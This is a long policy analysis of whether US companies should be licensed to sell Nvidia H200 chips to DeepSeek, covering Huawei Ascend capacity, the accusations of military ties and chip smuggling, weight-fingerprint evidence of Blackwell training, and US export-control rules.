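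In September, Liang told investors that training on more domestic chips was a major priority and that he expected Huawei to start delivering training chips to DeepSeek as early as the fourth quarter, according to two people cited in The Information's *DeepSeek Bets Big on Huawei Chips to Bypass U.S. Export Controls*. He probably meant the Ascend 950DT, which Huawei designed for training and planned to release by the end of the year.

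At least some of those chips have arrived. On 1 December DeepSeek released DeepInfer, the software it uses to run its models for users, and published operating data from Ascend 950DT machines running V4.1-Flash, an update of the smaller V4 model. The machines were already handling large numbers of users, according to *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code* (Chu, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times. So DeepSeek was running Huawei's training chip at scale by the date Liang had hoped for, but it described using the chip for inference. There is still no public account of DeepSeek pre-training a large model on Ascends.

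DeepInfer also supports Nvidia's SM100 chips, which belong to the Blackwell generation. That doesn't show that DeepSeek owns any, because developers outside China can use the software and DeepSeek could have tested it on rented machines.

### How the Ascend compares with the H200

Because the Ascend 950DT is half as fast as the H200, DeepSeek would need about 20,000 950DTs to pre-train V4-Pro in the 28 days that 10,000 H200s would take, even if it could use both chips equally well. Using more chips would also take more electricity and space and lead to more breakdowns. The 950DT's faster links help offset these drawbacks by making it easier to use many weaker chips together.

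The 950PR, which came out earlier in 2026, is mainly for inference. TrendForce relays a Chinese research firm's view that it falls between the H100 and the H200. That seems generous, because the H100 and H200 calculate at the same speed, and Architects' Tech Alliance's *How DeepSeek V4 and Huawei Ascend 950 Redefined China’s AI Chip Landscape* lists the 950PR at 1,000 trillion eight-bit operations a second, about half that speed. According to the minutes of the investor meeting, Liang went even further, considering Huawei's 950 SuperPod comparable in performance and price with Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 systems, which use Blackwell chips. This could be true of the whole systems but not of the individual chips, because a large enough group of Ascends could match a smaller Nvidia system.

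Software used to be the strongest reason to stay with Nvidia. Moving from CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, to Ascend means rewriting and retuning the parts of the code that do the heavy calculation. DeepSeek now writes many of these parts in TileLang, a language less tied to one maker's chips. This reduces performance by only 1% to 2%, according to the minutes, and Liang expected most of the remaining software problems to be solved within a year. DeepInfer is better evidence than his forecast because it shows that DeepSeek's engineers have got Ascend software working under real demand. But training, which failed in 2025, needs additional software.

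The biggest constraint is how many chips Huawei can make, according to both the minutes and outside analysts. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its older 910C chips in 2026, twice its 2025 output, according to a Chinese trade publication cited by TrendForce. American controls on chipmaking equipment slow its expansion, ARY News notes, and DeepSeek has to compete for the chips with much richer companies. DeepSeek's close work with Huawei may help it get chips sooner, because Huawei benefits when a famous model runs well on its hardware.

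Other Chinese chipmakers might eventually help. Biren's public relations staff told the Global Times that the company's next chip, which customers were testing, matched the H200. But matching one chip in a test is much easier than supplying thousands that can train a model together.

### What H200s would be worth to DeepSeek

ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s in the summer. The same number would have increased DeepSeek's compute by about half, if the minutes are right and its 20,000 "equivalents" are as fast as an H200. DeepSeek could have run more experiments and more reinforcement learning, or trained a model several times the size of V4-Pro in a few months. A model with 800 billion active parameters would have taken all 10,000 chips 15 months to train. DeepSeek would not have caught up with the American companies, which by Liang's estimate had 20 times as much compute.

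The H200s would have been most useful early in the year. When Reuters reported the conditional approval in January, DeepSeek had much less hardware than it had by May and no proven way to train on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Huawei's 950 series was not yet widely available. H200s would also have run DeepSeek's existing software with few changes. They became less useful with each month of delay, as DeepSeek found other chips and adapted its software to Huawei's.

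DeepSeek may no longer need H200s much for inference. It reports that each Ascend 950DT card brings in 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. A card earning that around the clock would take in $27,000, the price of an H200, in about nine weeks, before the cost of electricity and the rest of the server. With returns like that, DeepSeek would use any chip it could get, but Beijing wanted H200s kept for training.

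DeepSeek's need for H200s in training depends largely on whether it can pre-train its next large model on Huawei's new chips. If it can, H200s would be a useful supplement, mainly because Huawei can't make enough chips. If the attempt fails, as it did in 2025, DeepSeek will again depend on Nvidia hardware for its most important work, but Nvidia has stopped shipping the best chip it may legally sell to China.

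## The accusations against DeepSeek in Washington

Anyone selling H200s to DeepSeek would have to vouch for a company that American officials accuse of helping China's military and of training its models on banned chips. Alibaba and Tencent also face claims about military links, but most of their business is shopping, games and messaging. DeepSeek does little except develop AI models, so nearly every chip it buys is used for work that Washington wants to slow down.

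In 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers of illicitly copying the abilities of its Claude models, and OpenAI warned lawmakers that DeepSeek was targeting its models too, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek, more than 100 firms*. These complaints added to the distrust of DeepSeek, but they have little bearing on whether it would misuse a licensed chip.

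### Moolenaar's letter

On 28 January 2026, two days before China's conditional approval was reported, John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on the CCP, wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The committee had obtained internal documents from Nvidia. Moolenaar argued that Nvidia had helped DeepSeek catch up with the leading AI developers and that China's military was now using the results. According to Aaj News, Reuters mentioned the letter in its story on the approval and warned that any H200 purchase by DeepSeek could draw scrutiny from American lawmakers.

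Moolenaar quotes only a few phrases from the documents. According to one, DeepSeek's efficiency came from an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". He takes this to mean that Nvidia's staff helped DeepSeek fit its training software to the H800, and Bloomberg's headline, *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026), reflects his reading. Another is a boast about how few H800 hours V3 needed.

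Both phrases appear word for word in DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on V3, where they describe DeepSeek's own work. Nvidia's employees may have copied them into a summary for their managers, so the quotations are weak evidence that Nvidia did the co-design.

The other documents Moolenaar cites are about what Nvidia did with DeepSeek's finished models. Nvidia proposed offering DeepSeek to its business customers in a ready-to-run package, and it used R1 to write some of the low-level code that runs on its chips. Nvidia publicly announced both in early 2025. The committee may have stronger evidence of technical help, but Moolenaar doesn't quote it in the letter. He calls the help "extensive" in one place and "standard technical support" in another.

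Chipmakers routinely help large customers get more out of their hardware. Nvidia's stated aim, as Moolenaar quotes it, was to improve its own products and promote the AI "ecosystem flywheel", in which Nvidia sells more chips as more developers build on them.

Nvidia's help to DeepSeek was probably lawful. Moolenaar doesn't accuse Nvidia of breaking the law, and he writes that at the time DeepSeek was on no American blacklist and no public information identified it as a military contractor. DeepSeek trained V3 after the United States restricted exports of the H800 in October 2023, but the restriction did not stop Chinese companies from using chips they already had.

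Moolenaar was mainly concerned about future sales. He reasoned that if Nvidia had worked with DeepSeek without realising that the army would use DeepSeek's models, no seller could honestly certify that a Chinese buyer's H200s would stay out of military hands. He asked the Commerce Department for guidance on how it would prevent military use of the chips, and for a briefing by 13 February. He wanted strict enforcement even if it effectively ended H200 exports to China.

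An Nvidia spokesperson replied that China "has more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications" and that it would make no sense for the Chinese military to depend on American technology (Channels TV, 2026). The spokesperson added that the administration's critics were unintentionally helping foreign competitors.

This reply doesn't address what Nvidia did for DeepSeek, and its claim about the military is doubtful. The 2026 procurement records show defence-linked institutes still seeking restricted Nvidia chips, so dependence on American technology evidently didn't deter them, though China's armed forces may well have enough chips for the systems they already run.

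### Does DeepSeek work for the military?

Moolenaar relied on published research for the link between DeepSeek and the military. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, reported in March 2025 that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) was using DeepSeek's models for non-combat work. Moolenaar gave military hospitals and offices that plan for wartime mobilisation as examples. In October 2025 another think tank, the Jamestown Foundation, published a study based on military procurement records. It found that the PLA was adopting or testing DeepSeek-based tools for command and intelligence work, and that police forces were building the models into surveillance systems.

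The PLA very likely uses DeepSeek's models, which are capable, Chinese and free to download. Because anyone can download them, this use reveals little about DeepSeek, which can't prevent it and may not know about it. Similarly, Meta isn't a supplier to the PLA just because Chinese military researchers have built on its Llama models.

DeepSeek would be working for the military if, for example, it adapted a model to an army order or sent engineers to install one. Moolenaar's description of the research he cites includes no example of this. His strongest claim is that procurement records "confirm" DeepSeek is aligned with the Communist Party, but an army unit recorded as buying a DeepSeek-based tool could equally have bought it from an unrelated software company.

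A senior State Department official made the more serious accusation, telling Reuters in 2025 that DeepSeek had supported China's military and intelligence operations and had tried to use shell companies in Southeast Asia to get advanced American chips illegally. Reuters did not name the official, and its later summary of the claim included no evidence. The claim may be based on intelligence that the government can't publish, or it may describe more strongly the same use that the think tanks found.

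Moolenaar argues that the distinction hardly matters in China. The government encourages civilian companies and the armed forces to share technology, a policy called military-civil fusion, and Chinese law requires companies to cooperate with the intelligence services. DeepSeek might therefore have to help the military if officials asked. But the same is true of Alibaba, Tencent and every other Chinese buyer, so this is an argument against selling H200s to China at all rather than for treating DeepSeek worse than the companies that already have licences.

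The letter also cites tests by the security firm CrowdStrike, which ran R1 on its own computers. When a request touched on subjects that the Communist Party probably considers sensitive, the model was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws. CrowdStrike could not establish why. The result gives American programmers a reason to be careful with DeepSeek's models, though it has no bearing on who would use H200s in China. Moolenaar asked the Commerce Department to propose rules on using Chinese models in the United States.

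### DeepSeek's status on American lists

DeepSeek has a cleaner formal record than several companies that received H200 licences. In December 2025, nine Republican lawmakers asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to add DeepSeek to the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, according to Han's *US lawmakers urge Pentagon to add DeepSeek, Xiaomi*. On 8 June 2026, the Pentagon added 17 parent companies and 48 subsidiaries of previously listed companies, according to WilmerHale's *Pentagon Adds 65 New Entities to the 1260H List* (2026). The additions included Alibaba, Baidu and BYD.

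DeepSeek was apparently not on the Pentagon's updated list. Eight days after the update, a Reuters story mainly about DeepSeek mentioned that the memory-chip maker CXMT was on the list but did not say the same of DeepSeek. Being listed would have had little direct effect on DeepSeek. It bars a company from American defence contracts, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pentagon labels tech giant Alibaba and electric car maker BYD* (2026), and DeepSeek was never likely to win one.

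The Commerce Department's Entity List is a bigger threat. A committee of officials from Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and sometimes the Treasury decides whom to add. In 2025 it approved adding DeepSeek, two people told Reuters, but Commerce had not published the decision by June 2026. CXMT and more than 100 other companies were in the same position.

Commerce seems to have held back for diplomatic reasons. Several of Reuters' sources said Jeffrey Kessler of BIS had avoided listing Chinese companies since late 2025 because he feared raising tensions with Beijing. As of June, the department had not added anyone to the list since October, its longest pause in more than a decade. The bureau did not explain the gap or comment on DeepSeek.

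The next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian accused the US of overstretching the idea of national security and turning trade and technology into weapons, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). He did not address DeepSeek's conduct. Reuters could not reach the company outside business hours.

The pause ended on 23 November, when Commerce filed papers to list Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company suspected of helping to move Nvidia chips to China. The listing also covered its affiliates in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Wright (2026) in *The Trump Administration's Megaspeed Blacklisting Comes With a Glaring Loophole*. By early December, there was no public sign that DeepSeek had also been listed.

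Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List would matter less for H200s than for other products, because the chip already needs a licence to go to China. But BIS would no longer judge the application case by case and would probably refuse it. The listing would also cover American software and technology that DeepSeek can now get freely, and Nvidia might need a licence for some kinds of engineering help.

The committee's 2025 decision means several departments have already agreed that DeepSeek is a security risk. Some of them, including Defense and State, also review H200 applications. Their officials would presumably remember the decision if a seller applied to supply DeepSeek, whether or not Commerce had published anything.

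### The claims about Blackwell chips

The Information reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips. Its unnamed sources said the chips came through data centres in other countries, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). Nvidia replied that such smuggling "seems far-fetched" but that it pursued any tip it received, as quoted in ICT Business' *China Rejects Claims It Was Spying on Nvidia*.

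On 23 February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwell chips. The official said the chips were probably in a DeepSeek data centre in Inner Mongolia, and expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips (Reuters, *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*, 2026).

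The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had obtained the chips. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not respond. China's embassy in Washington objected to the "expansive use of export controls" but did not deny the claim.

The official's statement is somewhat more believable because the administration was licensing H200 sales and had little to gain from announcing that a famous Chinese company had obtained better chips. But people inside the administration disagreed about the sales, and an opponent might have wanted the story published. Until November, outsiders could only decide whether to trust the unnamed sources.

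### Traces of Blackwell in the models

On 12 November, Will DePue published technical evidence in Unemployment Labs' *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. Anyone can check it, because his method needs only the weights that the Chinese companies have released. DePue is a former OpenAI researcher who leads the nonprofit Unemployment Labs, according to TechCrunch reporting cited in Owen (2026), *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*.

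Before training begins, a developer's software fills a new model with random numbers. Computers calculate these numbers from a starting value, called a seed, so the same seed always produces the same sequence. A GPU splits this work among its processing units, and the number of units affects where each random number ends up in the model. Nvidia's H800 has 132 units, the Blackwell B200 and B300 have 148, and the Blackwell GB200 and GB300 have 152.

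Training then changes the weights, but a faint trace of their starting values survives. The trace can't be detected in any single weight, but it forms a measurable pattern across a very large number of them. DePue's group searched about six trillion combinations of seeds and hardware layouts for one that would reproduce the pattern in each model. A matching combination shows how many processing units the chip had.

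With so many attempts, a wrong combination will sometimes fit fairly well by luck. The researchers calculated that the best lucky match should reach about 8 sigma, where sigma measures how far a result stands out from random variation. The strongest match for each of the six models they identified was between 49 and 1,385 sigma, which is too high to be explained by luck.

| Company | Model | Released in 2026 | Matching chips | Estimated number of chips |
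|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | V4-Flash | April | B200 or B300 | 1,000–1,500 |
| DeepSeek | V4-Pro | April | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–2,500 |
| MiniMax | M3 | June | B200 or B300 | 500–600 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | July | GB200 or GB300 | 2,000–3,000 |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash | October | GB200 or GB300 | 1,100–1,650 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1-Pro | November | GB200 or GB300 | no separate estimate |

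The last model in the table may be a further-trained version of Kimi K3, because both started from the same seed. The chip numbers are rough estimates, which assume that each company trained its model on the kind of chip it started on, usually for two to three months. For V4-Pro, the full range is 750 to 6,000 chips. The same calculation gives 2,000 to 2,500 chips for V3, close to the 2,048 DeepSeek disclosed.

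Unemployment Labs also tested the method on 24 models whose developers had said what hardware they used, and it was right every time. For V4-Flash and Kimi K3, the researchers reproduced the match on real Blackwell chips. The only other explanation they found was specially configured AMD hardware, which the US also restricts. They ruled it out for V4-Flash and consider it very unlikely for V4-Pro and the rest.

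Someone therefore almost certainly created V4-Flash's starting weights on a Blackwell, and the same is nearly as certain for V4-Pro. This doesn't prove that DeepSeek also trained the models on Blackwells, because a developer could in principle generate a model's random starting weights on one machine and train it on others. But creating the starting weights is normally the first step of the training run, done on the same machines, and DeepSeek had no obvious reason to separate the two.

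The February official had described DeepSeek's use of Blackwells two months before the company released V4, and the weights later showed the expected pattern. These are different kinds of evidence, and together they make a strong case that DeepSeek trained V4 mostly on Blackwells. If DeepSeek removed other signs of American chips, as the official predicted, it did not remove this one. The pattern also makes it even less likely that DeepSeek pre-trained V4 on Huawei's Ascends.

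The newest Alibaba and Tencent models that the researchers could read matched Hopper chips. This distinguishes DeepSeek from those two companies, which were among the internet companies that received H200 licences. It doesn't rule out that Alibaba and Tencent used banned hardware, because the H800, H100 and H200 all leave the same trace, and the US has never allowed H100 sales to Chinese companies without a licence.

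### Were the Blackwells in China?

No one can tell from the weights where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke the law. If DeepSeek had Blackwells in Inner Mongolia, someone must have exported or resold them illegally, though DeepSeek might have bought them from a dealer. If it rented them in Malaysia, for example, that could have been legal at the time.

Only unnamed sources say the chips are in China. The February official was fairly specific, and The Information's sources also described chips entering the country. One piece of evidence against this is that the trace in V4-Pro matches the GB200 or GB300, which Nvidia mostly sells in liquid-cooled racks of 72 chips. Those racks are much harder to move and install discreetly than an ordinary eight-chip server. DeepSeek could have used smuggled servers for V4-Flash and rented racks abroad for V4-Pro, which would be consistent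 with the two models' different traces, but nobody has reported that it did.

DeepSeek probably had at least some banned chips in China. An official speaking for the government said so, an earlier news investigation reported the same, and no public evidence contradicts them. The evidence that DeepSeek used Blackwells is much stronger than the evidence that it obtained them illegally.

### What the military accusation means for a licence

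Under the January rule, a seller must certify that its H200s are not for a military user. Under American export regulations, military users include the armed forces, national police, intelligence agencies and any organisation whose activities are intended to support military uses. Building a model commissioned by an army would be enough to show that intention, but publishing one that anyone can download is hardly enough.

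If the State Department official was right that DeepSeek itself supports military operations, BIS should refuse a licence, since the seller couldn't truthfully make that certification. BIS would not have to publish its evidence, so it could base a refusal on intelligence that outsiders never see.

The answer is less clear if the PLA only downloads DeepSeek's models. Better chips would help DeepSeek build better models, which the PLA could then download. But the PLA could also download Alibaba's models, and BIS approved 75,000 chips for Alibaba, so refusing DeepSeek alone would do little to keep good open-weight models from the Chinese military.

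DeepSeek's paid service raises a more practical problem because, unlike a military unit that runs a downloaded model on its own computers, one that sends questions to DeepSeek's servers uses DeepSeek's chips. If those were H200s, DeepSeek could break the licence conditions even if it did nothing special for the military. BIS could require DeepSeek to screen its customers or, as Beijing also wanted, to use the chips only for training. Either condition would be hard to verify from Washington.

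### What the Blackwell accusation means for a licence

A licence relies heavily on the buyer's promises to the seller. If DeepSeek knowingly bought smuggled chips, its promises are hard to trust. Chris McGuire, the former official who later criticised the licences for listed companies, made this argument to Reuters in February. He said companies that "brazenly" violated the export controls could not be expected to obey a ban on using their chips for the military.

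This is a good reason to refuse DeepSeek, whether or not it has links to the PLA. The reason is much weaker if DeepSeek rented the Blackwells legally, because it would then have broken no promise and shown only that it wants computing power.

If DeepSeek can already train on Blackwells, as the same accusation holds, refusing it H200s would not keep it from advanced chips. How much a refusal would still limit DeepSeek depends on how many Blackwells it has. At its estimated size, the Blackwell cluster used for V4-Pro would have needed two to three months to train the model. A delivery of 10,000 H200s could do it in about 28 days, so it would provide two to three times as much computing power for training.

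Saif Khan, who worked on technology policy at the White House under President Biden, drew a similar conclusion in the Reuters story. He thought Chinese companies' reliance on smuggled Blackwells showed how short of chips they were, and that H200s would be a "lifeline". His argument fits what DeepSeek has said about its shortage. DeepSeek limited its service for V4 and waited for Huawei's new machines, which it would not have done if it had all the Blackwells it wanted.

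The Commerce Department's November rule on renting computing power abroad may have raised the value of a licence again. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), Moolenaar welcomed the rule as closing a loophole that China had exploited for years. If DeepSeek depended on rented Blackwells and the rule cuts them off, refusing it H200s would hurt it more now than in January, but the rule changes little if its Blackwells are in China.

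The February official would not say how the discovery would affect the administration's decision on whether to let DeepSeek buy H200s, which suggests officials still considered the question open a month after the Chinese approval. By November, approving a sale would have been very difficult. Ron Wyden and Richard Neal, the senior Democrats on the two congressional tax committees, were investigating the licences already granted, and complained in a letter published by the Senate Finance Committee (2026) of "a profound lack of due diligence". They didn't name DeepSeek, but every application in the published records rated its buyers a low risk, and they could easily have criticised one that gave DeepSeek the same rating.

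Nvidia also has more reason to avoid selling to DeepSeek. On 30 November, after Jensen Huang had returned as chief executive, it announced a new chief compliance officer and a national security team to assess the risks of its customers (Yildirim, 2026, *Nvidia Tightens Security Ahead of Jensen Huang's Hearings*). Three days later, senators from both parties questioned Huang about the smuggling of Nvidia's chips to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Even if BIS were willing to consider DeepSeek, Nvidia itself would have to vouch that the chips were safe with DeepSeek.

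## The argument over selling H200s to DeepSeek

The dispute over DeepSeek is part of a larger one about whether American companies should sell advanced AI chips to China at all. Nvidia has good reason to want DeepSeek as a customer, because other developers build on DeepSeek's models and software. But DeepSeek would also do more with the chips than most Chinese buyers to close the gap with American AI companies.

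### The case for selling

Supporters of the sales mainly want to keep Chinese developers reliant on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. A developer that trains models on Nvidia's chips tunes its code for CUDA, hires engineers who know it and borrows code from other CUDA users. The longer it does this, the harder it is to switch to Huawei. Jensen Huang wants Chinese developers to stay with Nvidia for this reason. Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, made the same case for the weaker H20 in July 2025, when he told CNBC that the US should sell China enough chips to get its developers addicted to American technology.

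DeepSeek matters more here than its size suggests. It publishes its models and much of its software, so when its engineers get a model running well on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei's other customers can use the result.

Huawei has replaced American software before. Jin and colleagues recount that after Huawei lost access to parts of the Android ecosystem, the development of OpenHarmony, an open operating system, reduced its reliance on a platform that others governed and gave other companies a system to build on. Supporters of chip sales fear the same could happen with CUDA. The comparison is limited because Huawei could write an operating system with its own programmers, but it needs factories and restricted equipment to make more chips.

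Supporters also want DeepSeek's money to go to Nvidia rather than Huawei. Ten thousand H200s would cost about $270 million, which Huawei could otherwise earn and spend on better chips. This argument was weak in 2026 because Huawei would probably have sold the same Ascend chips to someone else, but it will get stronger if Huawei's output catches up with its orders.

The last argument for the sales is that the United States gives up little. American companies can buy Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation, neither of which Nvidia may sell to China. The analyst Stacy Rasgon called H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market, according to Inquisitr. That fairly describes their effect on Nvidia's sales, but not necessarily their importance to a buyer that has far fewer chips than its American rivals.

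Some supporters worry more about the American chip industry than about China. Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, urges Congress to protect American technology without harming AI chipmakers. Lawmakers want to attach new export controls to the NDAA, the annual defence bill.

### The case against

Opponents argue that Chinese AI companies lack computing power more than anything else. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, apparently agrees. In the leaked minutes of his meeting with investors, he put the company's compute at about a twentieth of what the leading American companies had. The US can't do much about China's supply of engineers or electricity, but only a handful of companies make the best chips, and most of them are subject to American law.

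A leading AI developer also gets more out of a chip than an ordinary buyer does. BYD, which BIS cleared to buy 4,000 chips, mostly makes cars. DeepSeek would use the same number to build general-purpose models and then publish them, which would let every other Chinese company use the improvements. DeepSeek has also been unusually efficient with compute, so it would get more out of each extra chip than a more wasteful lab would.

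This is a good argument against supplying DeepSeek, but it applies almost as well to Alibaba, which trains and publishes leading models and already has a licence. Some of the benefit would also reach the United States. Jin and colleagues find that American researchers, including those at companies, work with Chinese open models at broadly similar rates to researchers in China.

Opponents also doubt that anyone can keep the chips in civilian use. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy thought this infeasible inside China, and Huang's recent testimony to Congress gives their view some support. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he told two House committees on 1 December that he was not familiar with the military uses of Nvidia's technology, including by its customers, and would defer to the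 government. But under the January rule the government relies on the seller to certify that a buyer is not a military user. If each relies on the other to check buyers, a military user could get the chips.

The committee's Republican majority, which favours tighter controls, wrote that summary. A chief executive also doesn't need to know each customer's business if his compliance staff do. But Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, who is in charge of compliance, gave a more damaging answer the next day. Asked about two suspected smuggling fronts named in H200 applications, he questioned whether preventing diversion within China mattered, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026).

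If it doesn't matter which Chinese organisation ends up with a chip, the US government has little reason to vet buyers one by one and only has to decide how many chips China may have. Many opponents would accept that reasoning and set the number at zero. Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said on 3 December that "if advanced chips are going to China, that door must be slammed shut" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). Leading Democrats agree with him. While President Trump was meeting Xi in September, Chuck Schumer, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim held a news conference to press Trump on the subject, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

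### How much compute the sales would add

Both sides make claims about the size of the effect, which depends mainly on how many chips arrive. Comparing H200 sales with what Huawei can supply gives a rough measure. Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. Counting each 910C as equal to an H200 gives a low estimate of what the H200s would add, because the 910C is somewhat slower. Counting it as half an H200, to allow for worse software and more breakdowns, gives a higher estimate.

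| H200s reaching the mainland | Where the number comes from | Increase over Huawei's 910C output, if the chips are equal | Increase, if a 910C is worth half an H200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45,000 | Rough estimate of deliveries by early November | 8% | 15% |
| 200,000 | Upper end of the limit Beijing was considering in July | 33% | 67% |
| 880,000 | Chips licensed by Washington by May, counting AMD's as H200s | 147% | 293% |

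The assumption about the 910C changes the result by a factor of two, while the number of chips changes it by a factor of almost 20. If China receives every licensed chip, the sales could more than double its supply of new AI chips, but actual deliveries add only a small amount.

The same figures give a rough idea of the American lead. This assumes that Huawei's output in 2026 was about 4% of Nvidia's, which is between the estimates for 2025 and 2027 that Del Sozzo and colleagues cite. It also assumes that this ratio measures computing power and that the two companies' chips are equal. The licensed chips would then raise China's new supply from 4% of Nvidia's output to about 10%, while the chips that actually arrived would raise it to 4.3%.

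These estimates cover only new supply. China's total compute is much harder to count. It would also include chips that Chinese companies bought before the controls, smuggled chips, the output of smaller Chinese chipmakers and perhaps computing power rented abroad. Each of these raises the total and so lowers the H200s' share of it.

For DeepSeek alone, a single delivery could matter much more. The leaked minutes put its compute at the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia chips, which implies about 400,000 for a leading American company. If those chips are equivalent to H200s, a delivery of 10,000, like those ByteDance and Tencent received, would cut the American lead from 20 times to about 13. A delivery of 75,000, the most BIS was reported to allow each buyer in May, would cut it to about four. DeepSeek could afford that many, since they would cost about $2 billion and it raised about $7 billion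 in 2026.

But those ratios assume that the American company buys no more chips. If it doubled its compute while DeepSeek waited for delivery, it would have about eight times DeepSeek's compute after a delivery of 75,000 chips and 27 times after a delivery of 10,000. With the smaller delivery, DeepSeek would have more chips than before but be further behind. The lead therefore depends on how fast American companies are building as well as on the size of the sale.

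Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate a drop from 23.6 to 3.54, which sounds more dramatic than any of this because it compares the best single chip each side can buy. It would describe the change in total compute only if China could buy as many H200s as American companies buy B300s, and neither government has allowed purchases close to that number.

### Would Beijing let its companies become dependent?

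The argument about dependence has an obvious weakness because the Chinese government is aware of it too. Lutnick himself said in the spring that Beijing was blocking H200 purchases to protect its chip industry and avoid relying on the US, according to The Decoder's *Ten Chinese firms including ByteDance reportedly get US clearance for AI chips*. Chinese officials later let in small numbers of chips for training and steered inference towards Chinese processors.

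Supporters can reply that Beijing's resistance proves them right. If H200s did no harm to Huawei, officials would have had less reason to keep them out while Chinese developers were short of compute. Those developers ordered far more of the chips than they received.

That reply shows that unlimited sales would probably hurt Huawei, but unlimited sales were never an option. Beijing can let in enough H200s to relieve a shortage and stop before they take customers from Huawei. The United States then supplies compute when China needs it most and gets little lasting Chinese dependence on American chips in return. Opponents of the sales have the stronger argument, at least on the evidence of 2026.

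Supporters can still argue that even a small number of H200s keeps some teams writing for CUDA, and that once Beijing shuts Nvidia out completely, it has every reason to finish the move to Ascends. This is plausible, but DeepSeek doesn't need legal H200s to stay on Nvidia's software. It probably trained V4 on Blackwells. Smuggled and rented chips run CUDA too, so some dependence continues even without legal sales. DeepSeek has also been reducing that dependence by writing more of its code in TileLang, which works with several makers' chips.

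American policy has made the problem worse. The reversals over the H20 gave buyers reason to doubt that supplies would last. The Decoder reports that the US government's 25% share also raised concerns in China about tampering, partly because the chips have to pass through the United States.

### Do DeepSeek's releases show that scarcity doesn't matter?

Anyone who argues that the controls have left DeepSeek severely short of compute has to explain why it keeps releasing good models. If it were that short, one might expect fewer models or worse ones.

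Opponents of sales can argue that if DeepSeek trained V4 on Blackwells, as the traces in the weights suggest, the model doesn't show what the company can do without advanced American chips. DeepSeek also lacked the compute to serve V4 as widely as it wanted. Its steady releases don't show how much better its models would have been with five times the compute.

This answer supports the idea that compute matters, but it means admitting that the controls leaked. Leaky controls can still keep a company much smaller than it would like to be, because smuggling or renting tens of thousands of Blackwells would be harder and more expensive than buying H200s with a licence.

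Supporters also argue that Chinese engineers have learned from scarcity to do more with less. Jin and colleagues found shifts towards open models and methods that save compute, which fit this view. The move towards open models was clearest when American policy restricted access to chips, and the researchers suggest that containment may have encouraged a more resilient Chinese AI industry. But a company that uses compute well still benefits from having more of it, and DeepSeek could run its efficient software on H200s too.

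The scarcity argument would look much weaker if DeepSeek pre-trained a leading model entirely on Huawei's chips and Huawei could supply enough chips for DeepSeek to do it again. There is no public sign of either yet.

### Caps, rented computing and tracking

There are several compromises between free sales and a ban, the simplest being a cap on volume. The January rule already has one, but it rises with Nvidia's American sales, regardless of the effect on China. A cap meant to preserve the American lead would instead equal the amount of compute the US was willing to let China have, minus what Huawei could supply. Neither kind of cap would by itself stop Alibaba from renting its H200s to DeepSeek.

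Another compromise is to rent computing power to Chinese companies from data centres outside China instead of selling them chips. DeepSeek's engineers would keep using CUDA, the data centre's owner could cut them off, and nobody could move the hardware to an army base. The owner would still find it hard to tell what a customer was training or whether it was acting for someone else.

The US government has moved in the opposite direction, making large rentals harder while still considering sales case by case. The Commerce Department's interim final rule, which took effect on 19 November, is meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

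The rule works by controlling the chips that go into data centres. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains the main steps:

- A company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
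- Compute is significant if it exceeds a total of 12 million TPP at one data centre or across several linked ones.
- A data centre that already provides that much must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face limits on future chip exports.
- Advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand now need a licence too, with an exception for American-owned users.

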